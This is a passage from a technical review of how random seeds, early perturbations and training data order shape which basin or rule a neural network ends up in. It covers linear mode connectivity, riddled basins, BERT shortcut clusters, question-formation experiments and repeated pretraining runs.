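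The main experiment trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. A perturbation of 0.01% at the start of training reliably produced a large barrier between the finished networks. The researchers then applied a perturbation of this strength to fewer and fewer weights, and found that changing a single weight, about one in a million, was enough. This disturbance is smaller than the rounding differences that hardware can introduce.

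The sensitivity fell quickly. The same perturbations caused much lower barriers when they came at step 125, 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through training, only perturbations of about 10% still produced a barrier. The early fall happened during the 500-step warm-up, when the learning rate rises from a low value to its peak, so the network became more stable while its learning rate was still increasing.

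Kwok and colleagues call this early sensitivity the butterfly effect, a term from chaos theory. In a simple chaotic system, a small gap between two runs grows exponentially. The gap between these networks did not grow exponentially in either parameter distance or barrier height, and the researchers do not identify the mechanism.

They also varied the training method:

- A warm-up ten times as long, covering 20% of training, made the network more stable.
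- A wider network with fewer layers and a similar number of parameters was the most stable of the single changes. Combining it with the longer warm-up helped further, but barriers still appeared after perturbations at the start.
- Replacing SGD with Adam made training less stable.
- The paper contradicts itself on batch size. Its main text reports that a batch four times as large improved stability, while an appendix reports higher barriers. An earlier study by Altıntaş and colleagues, from 2023, supports the main text. The paper's two accounts of weight decay conflict in the same way.

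Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, ran a similar experiment with one perturbation of size $10^{-7}$. They compared the two copies at many later points, including the end. For VGG-16, another image network, a large barrier appeared only if the perturbation came before about step 2,500 and the comparison came after it. Disagreement between the copies' answers followed the same pattern. For ResNet-20, the change came between steps 100 and 500, which fits the sharp fall that Kwok and colleagues saw by step 125.

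Zhou and colleagues then followed the tangent kernel of a single run after this early phase. They took the kernel at step 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 or 8,000 as a reference and measured how far later kernels turned away from it. The distance rose at first and then stayed nearly constant. They describe this as confinement to a narrow cone, in which the learned function keeps changing but only within a limited range of directions. Test accuracy was generally higher the later they froze the kernel, so the later changes still helped. Their evidence for the cone is limited to image classifiers and relies on the kernel, which measures the function only indirectly.

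### Dating a divergence and finding its cause

Branching experiments show when runs diverge, but not that particular early examples caused the divergence. In the design with one perturbation, both child runs train on the same examples after the branch, and a random change to the weights is enough to separate them. In the 2020 design, the child runs train on the same data set in different orders and with different alterations. A barrier between them shows that this noise mattered, but does not identify any batch or image as the cause.

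The comparison between the two kinds of perturbation comes closest to showing an effect of the data. At the start of training, an extra step on real images and a random push both led to large barriers. Later, the network was more sensitive to the extra step than to a random push of the same size, so the direction of the change matters by then. However, the experiment did not compare the effects of different batches.

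Branching could supply the two matched groups of runs this test needs. A researcher could copy one parent run 40 times at an early step, give 20 of the children one set of examples and the other 20 a different set, then train them all on the same data. Because runs are so sensitive early in training, trivial differences also scatter the children within each group, which makes an effect of the examples harder to detect.

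The experiments show that ordinary noise no longer changes a run's settled basin under the chosen training method, but not that the basin is permanent. Fort and colleagues point out that a higher learning rate can carry a run out of a narrow basin, and new data can change the loss surface.

### Longer pretraining can make fine-tuning less stable

Kwok and colleagues found that heavily pretrained small image models were very hard to disturb during fine-tuning on a new task, as expected if stability keeps increasing with training. They pretrained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 and perturbed one copy near the start of fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned from the final pretraining checkpoint, perturbations of up to 1% produced no measurable barrier. When they used a checkpoint from 0.24% of the way through pretraining, the barriers were more like those of a network trained from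 random weights.

The two fine-tuned copies still moved apart. Their final distance in parameter space was 39.4 after a 0.001% perturbation and 40.4 after a 1% perturbation, but there was no barrier between them in either case. Runs can therefore diverge in their parameters without ending in different basins.

The pattern changed with language models. The researchers took checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of language models with known random seeds, after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining and fine-tuned them. On QNLI and RTE, two tasks that require judging how two texts relate, the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. Longer pretraining also reduced stability in some cases when they fine-tuned OLMo, a billion-parameter model, on mathematical word problems. The effect may not be specific to language, since an image transformer with an extra round of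 training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as high as the same design without it.

Kwok and colleagues suggest that the model may overfit its pretraining data and become brittle. As evidence, they note that the longest-trained MultiBERT checkpoint had lower accuracy on the two tasks before fine-tuning. This evidence is weak because all three checkpoints were then close to 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing between two answers. After fine-tuning, the longest-trained checkpoint was the most accurate of the three on both tasks (91% on QNLI and 66% on RTE), despite its lower stability. The researchers averaged each fine-tuning result over only two runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

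### Are separate basins one solution with its neurons reordered?

A barrier can arise merely because two networks number the same units differently. Take a network with two units and the output

$$f(x)=v_1\max(0,u_1x)+v_2\max(0,u_2x)$$

In network A, the first unit has $u=v=1$ and the second has $u=v=-1$, so the network returns its input unchanged. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order. Halfway between A and B, all weights and outputs are zero. If the mean of the squared inputs is 1, the barrier is 1. Swapping B's units makes it identical to A and removes the barrier.

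As Kwok and colleagues recount, Entezari and colleagues proposed in 2022 that this is how barriers between trained networks arise. Ainsworth and colleagues followed in 2023 with algorithms that search for a suitable reordering. One of them, weight matching, looks for the reordering $P$ that brings the two sets of weights closest together:

$$\min_P\lVert\theta_A-P(\theta_B)\rVert$$

Reordering hidden units can sometimes remove the loss barrier between independently trained networks. If it can also remove the barrier between runs branched from the same checkpoint, an early perturbation might change only which unit performs which function.

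The children in a branching experiment start with identical weights and unit numbering, so any swap of units would have to happen after the branch. This is possible early in training, when the units have not yet taken on distinct roles.

Kwok and colleagues tested the idea by applying weight matching to their finished ResNets, but it did not lower the barriers. They consider this evidence of a real difference in function, because the same algorithm does lower barriers to some degree between networks with *different* starting weights. But matching gives only an upper limit on the barrier that remains after the best reordering. A more thorough search might find a better reordering, although the researchers think this unlikely. For the BERT models and image transformers, the algorithm left every unit in place, so the test provides little evidence about them.

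Comparisons that do not depend on the order of the units give stronger evidence. Kwok and colleagues measured how similarly two networks represent the same images in a late layer, using a score that reordering the units cannot change. Earlier and larger perturbations led to less similar representations, and pairs with higher barriers were generally less similar. Fort and colleagues' comparison of answers supports the same conclusion, since reordering does not change a network's answers either. Reordering may still make some barriers higher, but it cannot fully explain the difference between the children. Establishing how behaviour differs between basins requires separate tests that distinguish rival rules.

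### Riddled basins

The two-valley loss has a simple boundary at $w=0$, so a run that starts at 0.1 still reaches the same valley if its starting point is off by less than 0.1. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, propose that the basins of neural networks may have no such margin. Here a basin is the set of starting points from which training leads to a given outcome, not a region joined by low-loss lines. They call a basin riddled if every neighbourhood of every point in it, however small, contains a positive volume of starting points that lead elsewhere.

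To measure this, they start two runs from points at most $\varepsilon$ apart in each parameter and keep everything else the same. Let $f(\varepsilon)$ be the fraction of pairs that reach different outcomes. At small distances it follows a power law,

$$f(\varepsilon)\propto\varepsilon^{\phi}$$

where $\phi$ is the uncertainty exponent. For the two-valley loss $\phi$ is 1, so starting points that are ten times as precise leave a tenth as many uncertain pairs. The closer $\phi$ is to zero, the less extra precision helps.

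Ly and Gong first studied a minimal model with two hidden units and four weights:

$$f(x)=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{2}w_i^{(2)}\tanh\!\big(\sqrt2\,w_i^{(1)}x\big)$$

One experiment used full-batch gradient descent to train a network with two units on eight random data points. If the two units have the same weights, they receive the same gradients and stay equal. The equal-weight settings therefore form a plane that training can't leave, and the settings in which one unit's weights are the negative of the other's form a second such plane. Most runs approach one of the two planes, but at high learning rates some diverge to infinity.

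At a learning rate of 2.7, the weights never settle within the equal-weight plane but keep moving chaotically. Nearby runs are drawn towards the plane on average, but pushed away at some points on it. Runs were pushed away over 28.9% of 32-step stretches, compared with 0.7% of 512-step stretches. A run can therefore come very close to the plane, land near one of these points and end up at another outcome. Because the motion is chaotic, the initial weights that lead to an escape are scattered throughout the basin.

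The measured exponent was 0.080, so starting points that are ten times as precise reduce the fraction of uncertain pairs by only 17%. Halving the fraction takes about 5,800 times the precision, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 3 trillion times. Under Ly and Gong's power law, the fraction still falls to zero as $\varepsilon$ does, but so slowly that the improvement has little practical value. They describe this as a limit that no increase in precision can overcome, which is not strictly true. The result also depends on the high learning rate, since the same model showed no riddling at a rate of 0.1.

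They then trained about 500,000 networks with various architectures, data sets and optimisers. Their main example is a small VGG network with 12,036 parameters, trained for 30 epochs on handwritten digits, with wrong labels on half the training images. They kept the batch order fixed and defined the outcome by which units had shrunk almost to zero. One grid of starting points led to 1,772 different outcomes. Around a chosen starting point, the exponent was 0.000 ± 0.002 over ten orders of magnitude. Even among pairs of starting points that differed only by the smallest change the computer could represent, 47.7% led to different outcomes.

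Different units can vanish in two networks that compute the same function, so this count may exaggerate the practical difference. Ly and Gong also measured churn, the fraction of inputs on which two networks give different answers. Average churn was about 2.9%, however close together the runs started. The networks reached 97.6% test accuracy on average, and two networks with independent errors at that level would disagree on about 4.7% of test images. If churn was also measured on test images, the networks disagreed on few images, but on slightly more than the average network got wrong. Thirty-one other measures of similarity gave consistent results.

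Ly and Gong used fine-tuned BERT weights as the reference point and found an average churn of 27% on film reviews at a near-optimal learning rate. Two classifiers can't disagree more often than the sum of their error rates, so the average network must have misclassified at least 13.5% of the compared reviews. Some of the churn may therefore come from runs that trained badly. Churn was 0.1% at a learning rate 500 times lower, but the models learned less well. Ly and Gong found a similar trade-off between performance and reproducibility in most of their settings.

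### Sensitivity at all scales and early stabilisation

Ly and Gong varied the size of a perturbation at the starting point, while the branching studies mainly varied its timing. The results agree for perturbations at the start. Kwok and colleagues also found that the smallest perturbations they tried were enough to produce a barrier, and concluded that the network's state mattered more than the perturbation's size or direction.

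Later in training, the size of a perturbation clearly does matter. In Kwok and colleagues' experiment, tiny late perturbations did not often produce barriers, and halfway through training only a perturbation of about 10% did. Tiny late perturbations should often have produced barriers if runs stayed as sensitive at every scale as Ly and Gong's networks were at their starting points.

Ly and Gong make a weaker claim about late training, suggesting that the other basins fill less and less of the space around a run as it approaches its endpoint, but never disappear. The branching results do not rule this out. If one late perturbation in 100 changed the basin, an experiment with three runs per setting would miss it 97% of the time in any one setting. Early stabilisation would then mean only that changes of basin become rare.

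The learning rate does not fully explain the difference between the studies. Ly and Gong's main example used a rate of 0.1, and they found no comparable sensitivity at 0.001. But Fort and colleagues also trained at a constant 0.1, and in their experiment the barrier disappeared within a few epochs.

The outcome measures probably explain more. Two runs can differ in which units vanish, or disagree on 3% of images, and still have no barrier between them. Fort and colleagues found some disagreement even between children in the same basin. Ly and Gong's result therefore does not imply that half of all nearly identical starts lead to separate low-loss regions.

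An exponent of zero over ten orders of magnitude also has a simpler explanation. An ordinary boundary could look the same as a riddled basin if its folds were too fine for the experiment to resolve. Ly and Gong's main example ran for about 14,000 steps, so a gap between two runs that grew by an average of just 0.16% per step would be ten billion times larger by the end. Ly and Gong call their results for deep networks "consistent with" riddling, and the proof of the mechanism is much stronger for the model with four weights.

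A more direct test would combine the two designs by saving checkpoints throughout one run, applying perturbations of many sizes at each, and recording the barrier and the churn for hundreds of pairs of runs. If the basins are riddled, even the smallest late perturbations should occasionally produce a barrier, and the rate should barely fall as the perturbations shrink. If the basins have ordinary boundaries, perturbations below some threshold size should never produce a barrier, and that threshold should grow as training goes on.

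## Repeated runs on the same data: which rule each model learns

To find out how models differ in behaviour, researchers train many of them on data that two rules fit equally well, then test each model on examples where the rules give different answers. A loss barrier between two models does not measure this difference.

### Two rules for one training set

English forms a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary, a helping verb such as "does", to the front of the sentence. A learner could follow the linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, or the correct hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause.

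Both rules turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" They give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The linear rule moves the first auxiliary, "doesn't", which belongs to the clause about singing, and produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The hierarchical rule moves "does" and produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

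If the training questions include only sentences like the one about the dogs, both rules fit all of them, and ordinary test questions can't separate the rules either. An out-of-distribution test containing only sentences like the one about singing can separate them. A model scores 100% on this test if it follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it follows the linear rule. A score in between is harder to interpret, because the model may apply each rule to some sentences or follow neither.

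McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) used this design in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* to compare recurrent networks, an older type that reads a sentence one word at a time. They trained 100 copies of each architecture and found that the architecture had a large effect. LSTMs, a common kind of recurrent network, nearly always moved the first auxiliary, and the median copy moved the main one in at most 5% of test sentences.

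Copies of a single architecture also differed widely. In one simple design, copies that differed only in their random seed chose the main auxiliary in anywhere from 17% to 90% of test sentences. Because the seed set both the starting weights and the order of the examples, the experiment could not show which of the two mattered.

### Fine-tuned models with equal accuracy

Similar variation occurs in models trained on natural text. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, Google's language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random initial weights of a new output layer and the order of the training examples.

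On ordinary test questions, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Pairs of copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average, compared with about 72% expected if their errors had been independent.

The out-of-distribution test targeted shortcuts, such as answering yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. This shortcut fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The copies' accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. The copies differed in how much they relied on the shortcut, but even the best were only modestly better than chance, so none had clearly learned the correct rule. Their performance was reasonably consistent on five of the test's six main categories.

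The small spread on ordinary questions may come mostly from chance in which questions the test set contains. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned BERT 1,000 times on another task and found a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points in test error. It estimates that only 0.21 points would remain on an unlimited test set, so about 93% of the measured variance came from the limited choice of test questions. For a larger version of BERT, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of the variance would remain. Chance in the choice of questions can't explain a range of 66 points, however, because with 1,000 test sentences it would produce a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points.

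Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, linked these differences to basins. From the same 100 models, they compared the five that relied least on the word-overlap shortcut with the five that relied on it most. They found no loss barrier between models within each group, but they did find one between the groups, even when they measured loss on ordinary test questions.

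They then sorted the full set of models into two clusters, using only the loss on ordinary questions. For each pair of models, they measured the highest barrier on any part of the straight line between them. A model's cluster predicted how well it would do on the shortcut test. Models in the smaller cluster tended to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. Models in the larger cluster were sensitive to grammar but tended to use a different shortcut, in which a sentence implies any complete clause inside it. By that shortcut, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept". Models near the boundary between the clusters showed a little of both behaviors.

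Juneja and colleagues also tracked models as they were fine-tuned to recognise duplicate questions. Some models that relied on the shortcut but were near the boundary moved towards the other cluster. Those near the centre of their cluster moved further into it. The researchers conclude that basins can trap a run, and that its early position may predict its final strategy.

This is direct evidence that an early difference can persist, but the falling learning rate in Google's standard BERT training code may have helped it persist, as in the blur experiments. The experiment varied both the order of the examples and the weights of the output layer at once, so it does not show that particular early examples put a model in one basin or the other.

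### How the training data change the odds

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, also studied question formation, using small transformers trained from random weights. Their training sets combined 50,000 questions that fit both rules with 50,000 statements that the model only had to repeat. The model doesn't have to choose which auxiliary to move when it repeats a statement, so the statements could include sentences like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" without showing the model how to turn them into questions.

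In this sentence, a clause separates the main subject from its verb, which linguists call centre embedding. In a right-branching sentence such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the extra clause comes at the end. A model can predict right-branching sentences fairly well from neighbouring words, but for centre-embedded ones it helps if the model tracks which subject belongs to which verb.

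Qin and colleagues trained models with 50 seeds on each mix of statements. Every model reached 100% accuracy on ordinary test questions. Without centre-embedded statements, no model learned the hierarchical rule. When all the statements were centre-embedded, the models strongly favoured it. The mix of statements therefore influenced how the models formed questions.

Replacing 1% of the centre-embedded statements in the training data with right-branching ones made the models much less likely to learn the hierarchical rule. When 99% of the statements were right-branching, the models reliably learned the linear rule. Removing the remaining 1% of centre-embedded statements raised out-of-distribution accuracy to about 25%, the level of guessing, because the models no longer followed either rule.

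In every mix, runs with stable out-of-distribution accuracy ended at either 0% or 100%. When 10% of the statements were right-branching, some stable runs ended at 0% and others at 100%. In other runs, out-of-distribution accuracy kept swinging while accuracy on ordinary questions remained perfect. Mixed data produced more of these unstable runs.

To measure instability, Qin and colleagues used total variation, the average change in accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart:

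$$TV=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\lvert Acc_t-Acc_{t-1}\rvert$$

Here $Acc_t$ is the out-of-distribution accuracy at checkpoint $t$, and $|T|$ is the number of checkpoints. A run that jumps between 0% and 100% at every checkpoint has a total variation of 1. If a run of 300,000 steps switches once, from 0% to 100%, its total variation is 1/150, or about 0.007. A run can therefore have a low total variation and count as stable even though it changed its rule.

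Diversity, the number of different sentence structures among the statements, influenced whether the models learned a general rule at all. With fewer than five centre-embedded structures, training was stable but the models learned no general rule. They formed questions correctly for structures they had seen and guessed on very different ones. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable. With at least 50, the models reliably learned the hierarchical rule. The same three patterns appeared with 99% right-branching statements, except that high diversity led to the linear rule, so complexity influenced which rule the models learned.

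In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Discovering Periodic Orbits in the Gravitational Three-Body Problem*, Kollias and Matzakos (2026) also compared the effect of the data with that of the starting weights. They trained networks to find the paths of three bodies that attract one another. Each network had to fit 90 noisy measurements and obey Newton's equations without being given the bodies' starting positions or speeds. Many different orbits roughly satisfy both requirements.

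The measurements came either from a Lagrange orbit, where the bodies form an equilateral triangle, or from a Broucke–Hadjidemetriou–Hénon (BHH) orbit, where one body makes a large loop around two smaller ones. In an Euler orbit, the bodies stay in a line. The starting weights came from one of two random distributions, uniform or normal. With 100 seeds for each combination they tried, the results were:

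| Source of measurements | Starting weights | Lagrange | Euler | BHH-like | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrange orbit | Uniform | 71 | 11 | 12 | 6 |
| Lagrange orbit | Normal | 65 | 11 | 13 | 11 |
| BHH orbit | Uniform | 38 | 17 | 28 | 17 |

Changing the source of the measurements significantly shifted the distribution of orbits ($p<0.001$), but changing the distribution of the starting weights did not ($p=0.62$). Within each row, the seed still determined which orbit each run found.

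This is a weak test of the starting weights, because the two distributions have the same mean and variance. Kollias and Matzakos also warn that 100 seeds per group could miss small effects. The solutions also did not fit equally well. When the measurements came from a Lagrange orbit, runs that found such an orbit ended with an average loss of 0.27, while the other groups averaged between 0.40 and 0.48. Some of the variety may therefore come from runs that had not found the best available solution.

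Both studies changed the data for the whole run. They show that the content of the data affects which solution a model reaches, but they don't show that early data have more influence than late data.

### Two peaks across seeds

When runs end at opposite extremes, their average score can be far from the score of any single run. For example, if 80 of 100 runs score 100% and the other 20 score 0%, the average is 80%.

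Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found such two-peaked results in several tasks. In one, they trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each model size. One-layer models added the shorter numbers perfectly but never managed the 40-digit ones. At many larger sizes, the runs split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group, and the share of successful runs rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump because one run happened to fall in the low group and the next in the high group.

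Two peaks can also arise from the way researchers score a test. An answer with one wrong digit gets no credit, so a small difference between models can look like the difference between success and failure. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by using the model's largest loss on any single digit of the correct answer, a measure that changes smoothly, and still found two groups.

They also repeated the question-formation experiment with 80 seeds per setting and 600,000 training steps, twice as many steps as Qin and colleagues used. Most six-layer models scored 100% out of distribution, but some scored 0%, even when all the statements favoured the hierarchical rule. Doubling the length of training therefore did not make every run learn the hierarchical rule, though the learning rate fell throughout these runs too.

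Models with three layers had a single peak at about 70%. The smaller models were more consistent between runs because few of them fully learned either rule, so consistency does not always mean that models have learned a rule.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models. They gave the final layers new random weights and trained 80 versions of the smallest model on a mix of news text and multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the data, some models scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format, while the rest scored 25% or more. When the questions made up more than 20%, all the models learned the format. The distribution of the models' losses on the training text had only one peak, so ordinary training statistics would not have revealed the split.

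### Data order against initial weights

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) varied the starting weights and the data order separately in small transformers that classified strings of brackets as valid or invalid.

Two rules fit the training data. The counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that no bracket closes before it opens. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()". The counting rule also accepts "())(", which appears only in the out-of-distribution test, but the nesting rule rejects it.

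The researchers trained 270 models, covering 18 combinations of depth, width and weight decay. For each combination, they crossed five seeds for the starting weights with three seeds for the data order. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings. Out of distribution, 66 always followed the counting rule, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Depth had a large effect. Of the 66 models that always followed the counting rule, 61 had one layer, five had three layers and none had two.

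To measure the effect of data order, Li and colleagues held the starting weights fixed and calculated the range of out-of-distribution accuracy across the three orders. They then held the order fixed and calculated the range across three of the five weight seeds, chosen at random. They used only three seeds because a range over all five would usually be wider, even if weights and order had equal influence.

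The two factors had similar effects. Each often changed out-of-distribution accuracy by ten percentage points or more, and in extreme cases by over 90. Li and colleagues note that Dodge and colleagues reported comparable effects of weights and order in 2020 when fine-tuning BERT.

This shows that data order alone can change which rule a model learns, but not that the content of particular early examples was responsible. If runs are as sensitive at the start as the branching experiments suggest, any change could change the outcome, and order and weights would have similar effects. The order seed also affected the whole run, because it set a different order for each of the five passes through the same 200,000 strings. Changing the order of only the first pass in some runs and only the last pass in others would show whether the early order has more influence.

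### Traces of an early heuristic

On strings unlike those in their training data, some of the bracket models behaved as if they had kept a shortcut from early in training. Of the 30 models with one layer and no weight decay, 18 ended up accepting the strings that began with an opening bracket and rejecting the rest.

On the training data, this shortcut gives the right answer for every valid string but for only half of the invalid ones, or 75% in total. All 18 models scored at least 99% on such data, so they must have used a more accurate rule there. Other one-layer models seemed to use the first-symbol shortcut on unfamiliar strings before they settled on the counting rule. Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut comes from a leftover circuit, which the model learns to suppress on familiar strings but not on others.

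Weight decay seems to remove it, since all 60 one-layer models trained with weight decay followed the counting rule. This fits the leftover-circuit explanation, because a penalty on large weights shrinks parts of the network that no longer help to reduce the loss.

The evidence is indirect because Li and colleagues inferred the circuit from the models' answers and did not locate it in the network. They could check individual answers at only five checkpoints per run. They also did not change the early data, so the shortcut might have formed under any order of examples.

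Models that follow the same rule can also work differently inside. Attention heads are the components that decide which parts of the input to use. In models with two or three layers, Li and colleagues used only ordinary strings to look for heads that tracked whether the brackets were properly nested. Of the models with such a head, 96% mostly followed the nesting rule out of distribution. However, blocking the attention patterns made some models follow the rule less and others follow it more. The heads were therefore a good sign of which rule a model had learned, but they did not always carry it out.

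### Late changes of rule

A rule that a model learns early may not last. In grokking, a network fits its training data and only much later starts to do well on unseen data. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) describes a version called structural grokking, in which a model changes from a linear to a hierarchical rule long after its accuracy on ordinary test data has stopped improving.

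On the original question-formation data, Qin and colleagues found that every run initially reached 0% accuracy out of distribution, which means all the models followed the linear rule at that point. This happened after the training loss had levelled off. Accuracy then began to rise, but at different times in different runs and often with large swings. Some runs were still unstable at the end of training, even though the learning rate had been falling throughout.

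These results are strong evidence that the first rule a model learns is not always permanent. They also show that judging a model too early can mislead, because a check when all the runs scored 0% would have found no difference between them, although they later diverged. For an unstable run, a check a few thousand steps earlier or later could give the opposite answer.

The bracket models gave similar results. Those that settled on the counting rule often did so at about the time they mastered the training data, while those that settled on the nesting rule usually took longer.

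Qin and colleagues attribute late changes of rule to competition between different parts of the training data. When nearly all the statements favoured one rule, models learned that rule directly. When some statements favoured one rule and some the other, training was unstable, which left room for a late change. The two-feature model from the section on gradient steps stays locked in because its later data contain no such competition. But in question formation, training on the statements can keep rewarding a model for tracking sentence structure, even after it answers every training question correctly.

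Some mechanisms form in much the same way in many models. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that came after it. Olsson and colleagues, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), reported that such heads appeared abruptly, early in training, in language models of widely different sizes, provided they had at least two layers. This is probably because text contains many repeated phrases, so induction heads reduce the loss, and no alternative works as well. The training questions about unicorns, by contrast, favour neither of the two rules. Runs can therefore differ widely where the data leave the choice of rule open, even though induction heads form consistently.

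### SGD as an approximate Bayesian sampler

Another argument against path dependence holds that training mostly finds whichever solutions take up the most room in parameter space, regardless of the route. Mingard and colleagues tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (2021). They compared the share of SGD runs that end in a particular function with that function's share of all the parameter settings that fit the training data:

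$$P_B(f\mid S)=\frac{\text{volume of parameters that fit } S \text{ and compute } f}{\text{volume of all parameters that fit } S}$$

Here $S$ is the training set, $f$ is a function that fits it, and the distribution of the random weights determines how much each region counts towards the volume. $P_B$ is a Bayesian posterior, so it does not depend on the order of the examples. Mingard and colleagues approximated it mathematically, because random weights almost never fit a large data set. The two shares correlated closely across a range of architectures and data sets, and the remaining differences depended on the training settings.

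If SGD were an exact sampler of this kind, different runs could still learn different rules. Suppose the linear rule takes up 70% of the volume that fits the training data and the hierarchical rule 30%. About 70% of runs would then learn the linear rule, whatever the order of the examples. Large differences between seeds are therefore consistent with Mingard and colleagues' account. If changing which examples came early altered the 70% while the full training set stayed the same, that would be evidence against it.

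Ash and Adams found a gap in accuracy between warm-started and fresh networks that finish training on the same data. An exact Bayesian sampler would show no such gap, so this is evidence that SGD does not behave like one. A higher learning rate can close the gap, so how closely SGD resembles a Bayesian sampler probably depends on the training method.

A similar test for rule choice would need many runs. With 50 runs in each of two groups and a true rate of 70% in both, the standard error of the difference would be about nine percentage points.

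One method in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang et al., 2022) draws random weights repeatedly until a network classifies every training example correctly. Each draw is independent, so early data and early updates cannot affect the result. Networks found this way were about as accurate on test data as networks trained with SGD.

Random search works only for very small training sets. If a random network had an even chance of getting each two-way label right, fitting 20 examples would take about a million draws on average, and fitting 40 would take about a trillion. The result shows that networks can generalise without gradual training. But it compares accuracy, and the 100 BERT models show that equally accurate models can follow very different rules. It therefore does not settle whether SGD and random search would find the same rules equally often.

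### Which results show lock-in

Most of the experiments with repeated seeds, including the 100 BERT models, the two-peaked results and the grid of weight and order seeds, show only variation between runs. A different seed can lead to a different rule, but none of these experiments changed specific early examples or tested whether later data could reverse the outcome.

The clusters that Juneja and colleagues found come closer to lock-in, because some models stayed with a shortcut when the same training data also allowed another strategy. The leftover first-symbol shortcut may be a second case, though it survived only without weight decay and only on kinds of string missing from the training data. Both cases are evidence of persistence under one training method, and the role of early data in them remains unknown.

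Early solutions do not always lock in. All the runs on the original question data began with the linear rule, and many later moved away from it through structural grokking. To test whether the runs that stay at 0% are locked in, researchers could add training questions that only the hierarchical rule answers correctly. If such a model took much longer to learn the hierarchical rule than a new model trained on the same mixture, its early solution would be holding it back. If it switched quickly, the linear rule had lasted only because the original training questions never contradicted it.

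## Early data in language model training

Researchers can train a small image network hundreds of times, but they rarely retrain a large language model from scratch because each run is expensive. Most of that expense is for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, usually by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Post-training follows, with fine-tuning on example conversations and often reinforcement learning.

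Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, estimate that pretraining one model with 6.9 billion parameters takes about 20,000 hours on an H100, a processor for AI training. Comparing early, middle and late positions for one set of documents, with five random seeds each, would therefore take about 300,000 hours. They trained only one model per condition, so part of any difference between two conditions may come from the seed.

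### Repeated pretraining runs

A few collections of repeated training runs show how much the random seed matters. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) released 25 copies of BERT that differed in starting weights and data order. Training each copy took 4.5 days on 16 Google TPU chips. The original BERT scored within the range of the copies on most standard tests, but it beat all 25 at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than they did at reading comprehension. These exceptions could be due to chance or to small differences in the training setup and data.

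Their main concern was that a result from one checkpoint may not hold for the training procedure in general. They proposed measuring the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing a random sample of the runs and a random sample of the test questions, then recalculating the average score. To test a change in training, they suggested comparing models trained with and without it from the same seed. The experiments below on the timing of text in pretraining lack such repeated pairs.

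*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes a later collection of training runs, ten at each of five sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Every run took 143,000 steps through the same 300 billion tokens of English text. Each run's seed set both the starting weights and the order of the documents.

Average accuracy was similar across seeds at each size. The models also went through similar phases at similar times. They began to give non-random answers around step 1,000 and improved most from then until step 10,000. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, accuracy dropped at every size except the largest.

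Individual answers varied more. The researchers compared each run's multiple-choice answers with those of seed 0, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5 from step 10,000. If chance agreement is 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means two models give the same answer to 62.5% of questions. The early peak is probably misleading, because van der Wal and colleagues suspect the models all began by choosing the same wrong answers.

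Seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model were outliers among the 50 runs. Their loss spiked during training, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. The researchers sorted all the checkpoints into five states, based on statistics of the weights such as their size and spread, to see when these two runs went wrong. The other runs passed through the states in order, but these two departed from that order long before their accuracy fell.

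That early departure is visible in hindsight, but it was too weak a sign to predict the failures at the time. The researchers could predict final accuracy reliably only from at least the first 120,000 steps, or 84% of the run. It is also unclear from this collection whether the data order or the starting weights caused the two failures, because changing the seed changed both.

The results suggest that most seeds lead to models of similar general ability. They don't show that these models follow the same rules, because the tests were not designed to tell different rules apart. The largest models tested are also small by current standards. Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with seven billion parameters each in 2024, but did not release the checkpoints.

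### Safety text at different points in pretraining

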